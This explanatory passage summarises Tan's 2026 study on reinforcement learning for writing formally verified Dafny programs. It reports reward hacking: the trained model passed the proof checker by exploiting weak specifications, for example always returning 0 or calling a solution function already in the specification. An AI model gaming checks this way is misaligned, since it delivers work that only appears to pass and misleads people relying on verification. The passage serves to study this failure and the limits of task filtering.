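In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. An average of 1 would mean that every program passed, and programs that compiled but failed the proof earned partial credit. Tan then read the outputs for five of the tasks at successive points in training and found that many of the programs that passed did not really solve the task.

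One task asked for the answer to a packing problem, but the specification only required a result of at least zero. The model wrote a program that always returns 0. In another task, about the remaining area of a farm, the specification contained a function that calculates the answer, and the model's program just called it. Both programs meet their specifications, so the checker correctly accepted them, and testing it more carefully or running it many times would not change the result.

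Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 tasks for difficulty and for how well their specifications matched the intended problem, and kept 1,149. In a new training run on these tasks, the average reward on held-out tasks started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The new set drew on more sources and required a different output format, so we can't tell from the lower scores how much of the earlier reward came from weak specifications. A later run reached 31.1% verified programs on the filtered tasks, but it used a larger model and allowed up to four attempts per task.

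Simple filters can stop a model from rewriting the specification or switching off the proof, but they can't check whether the original specification describes what its author wanted. In Tan's experiment, a language model made that judgement, and an exact checker would not catch its mistakes.
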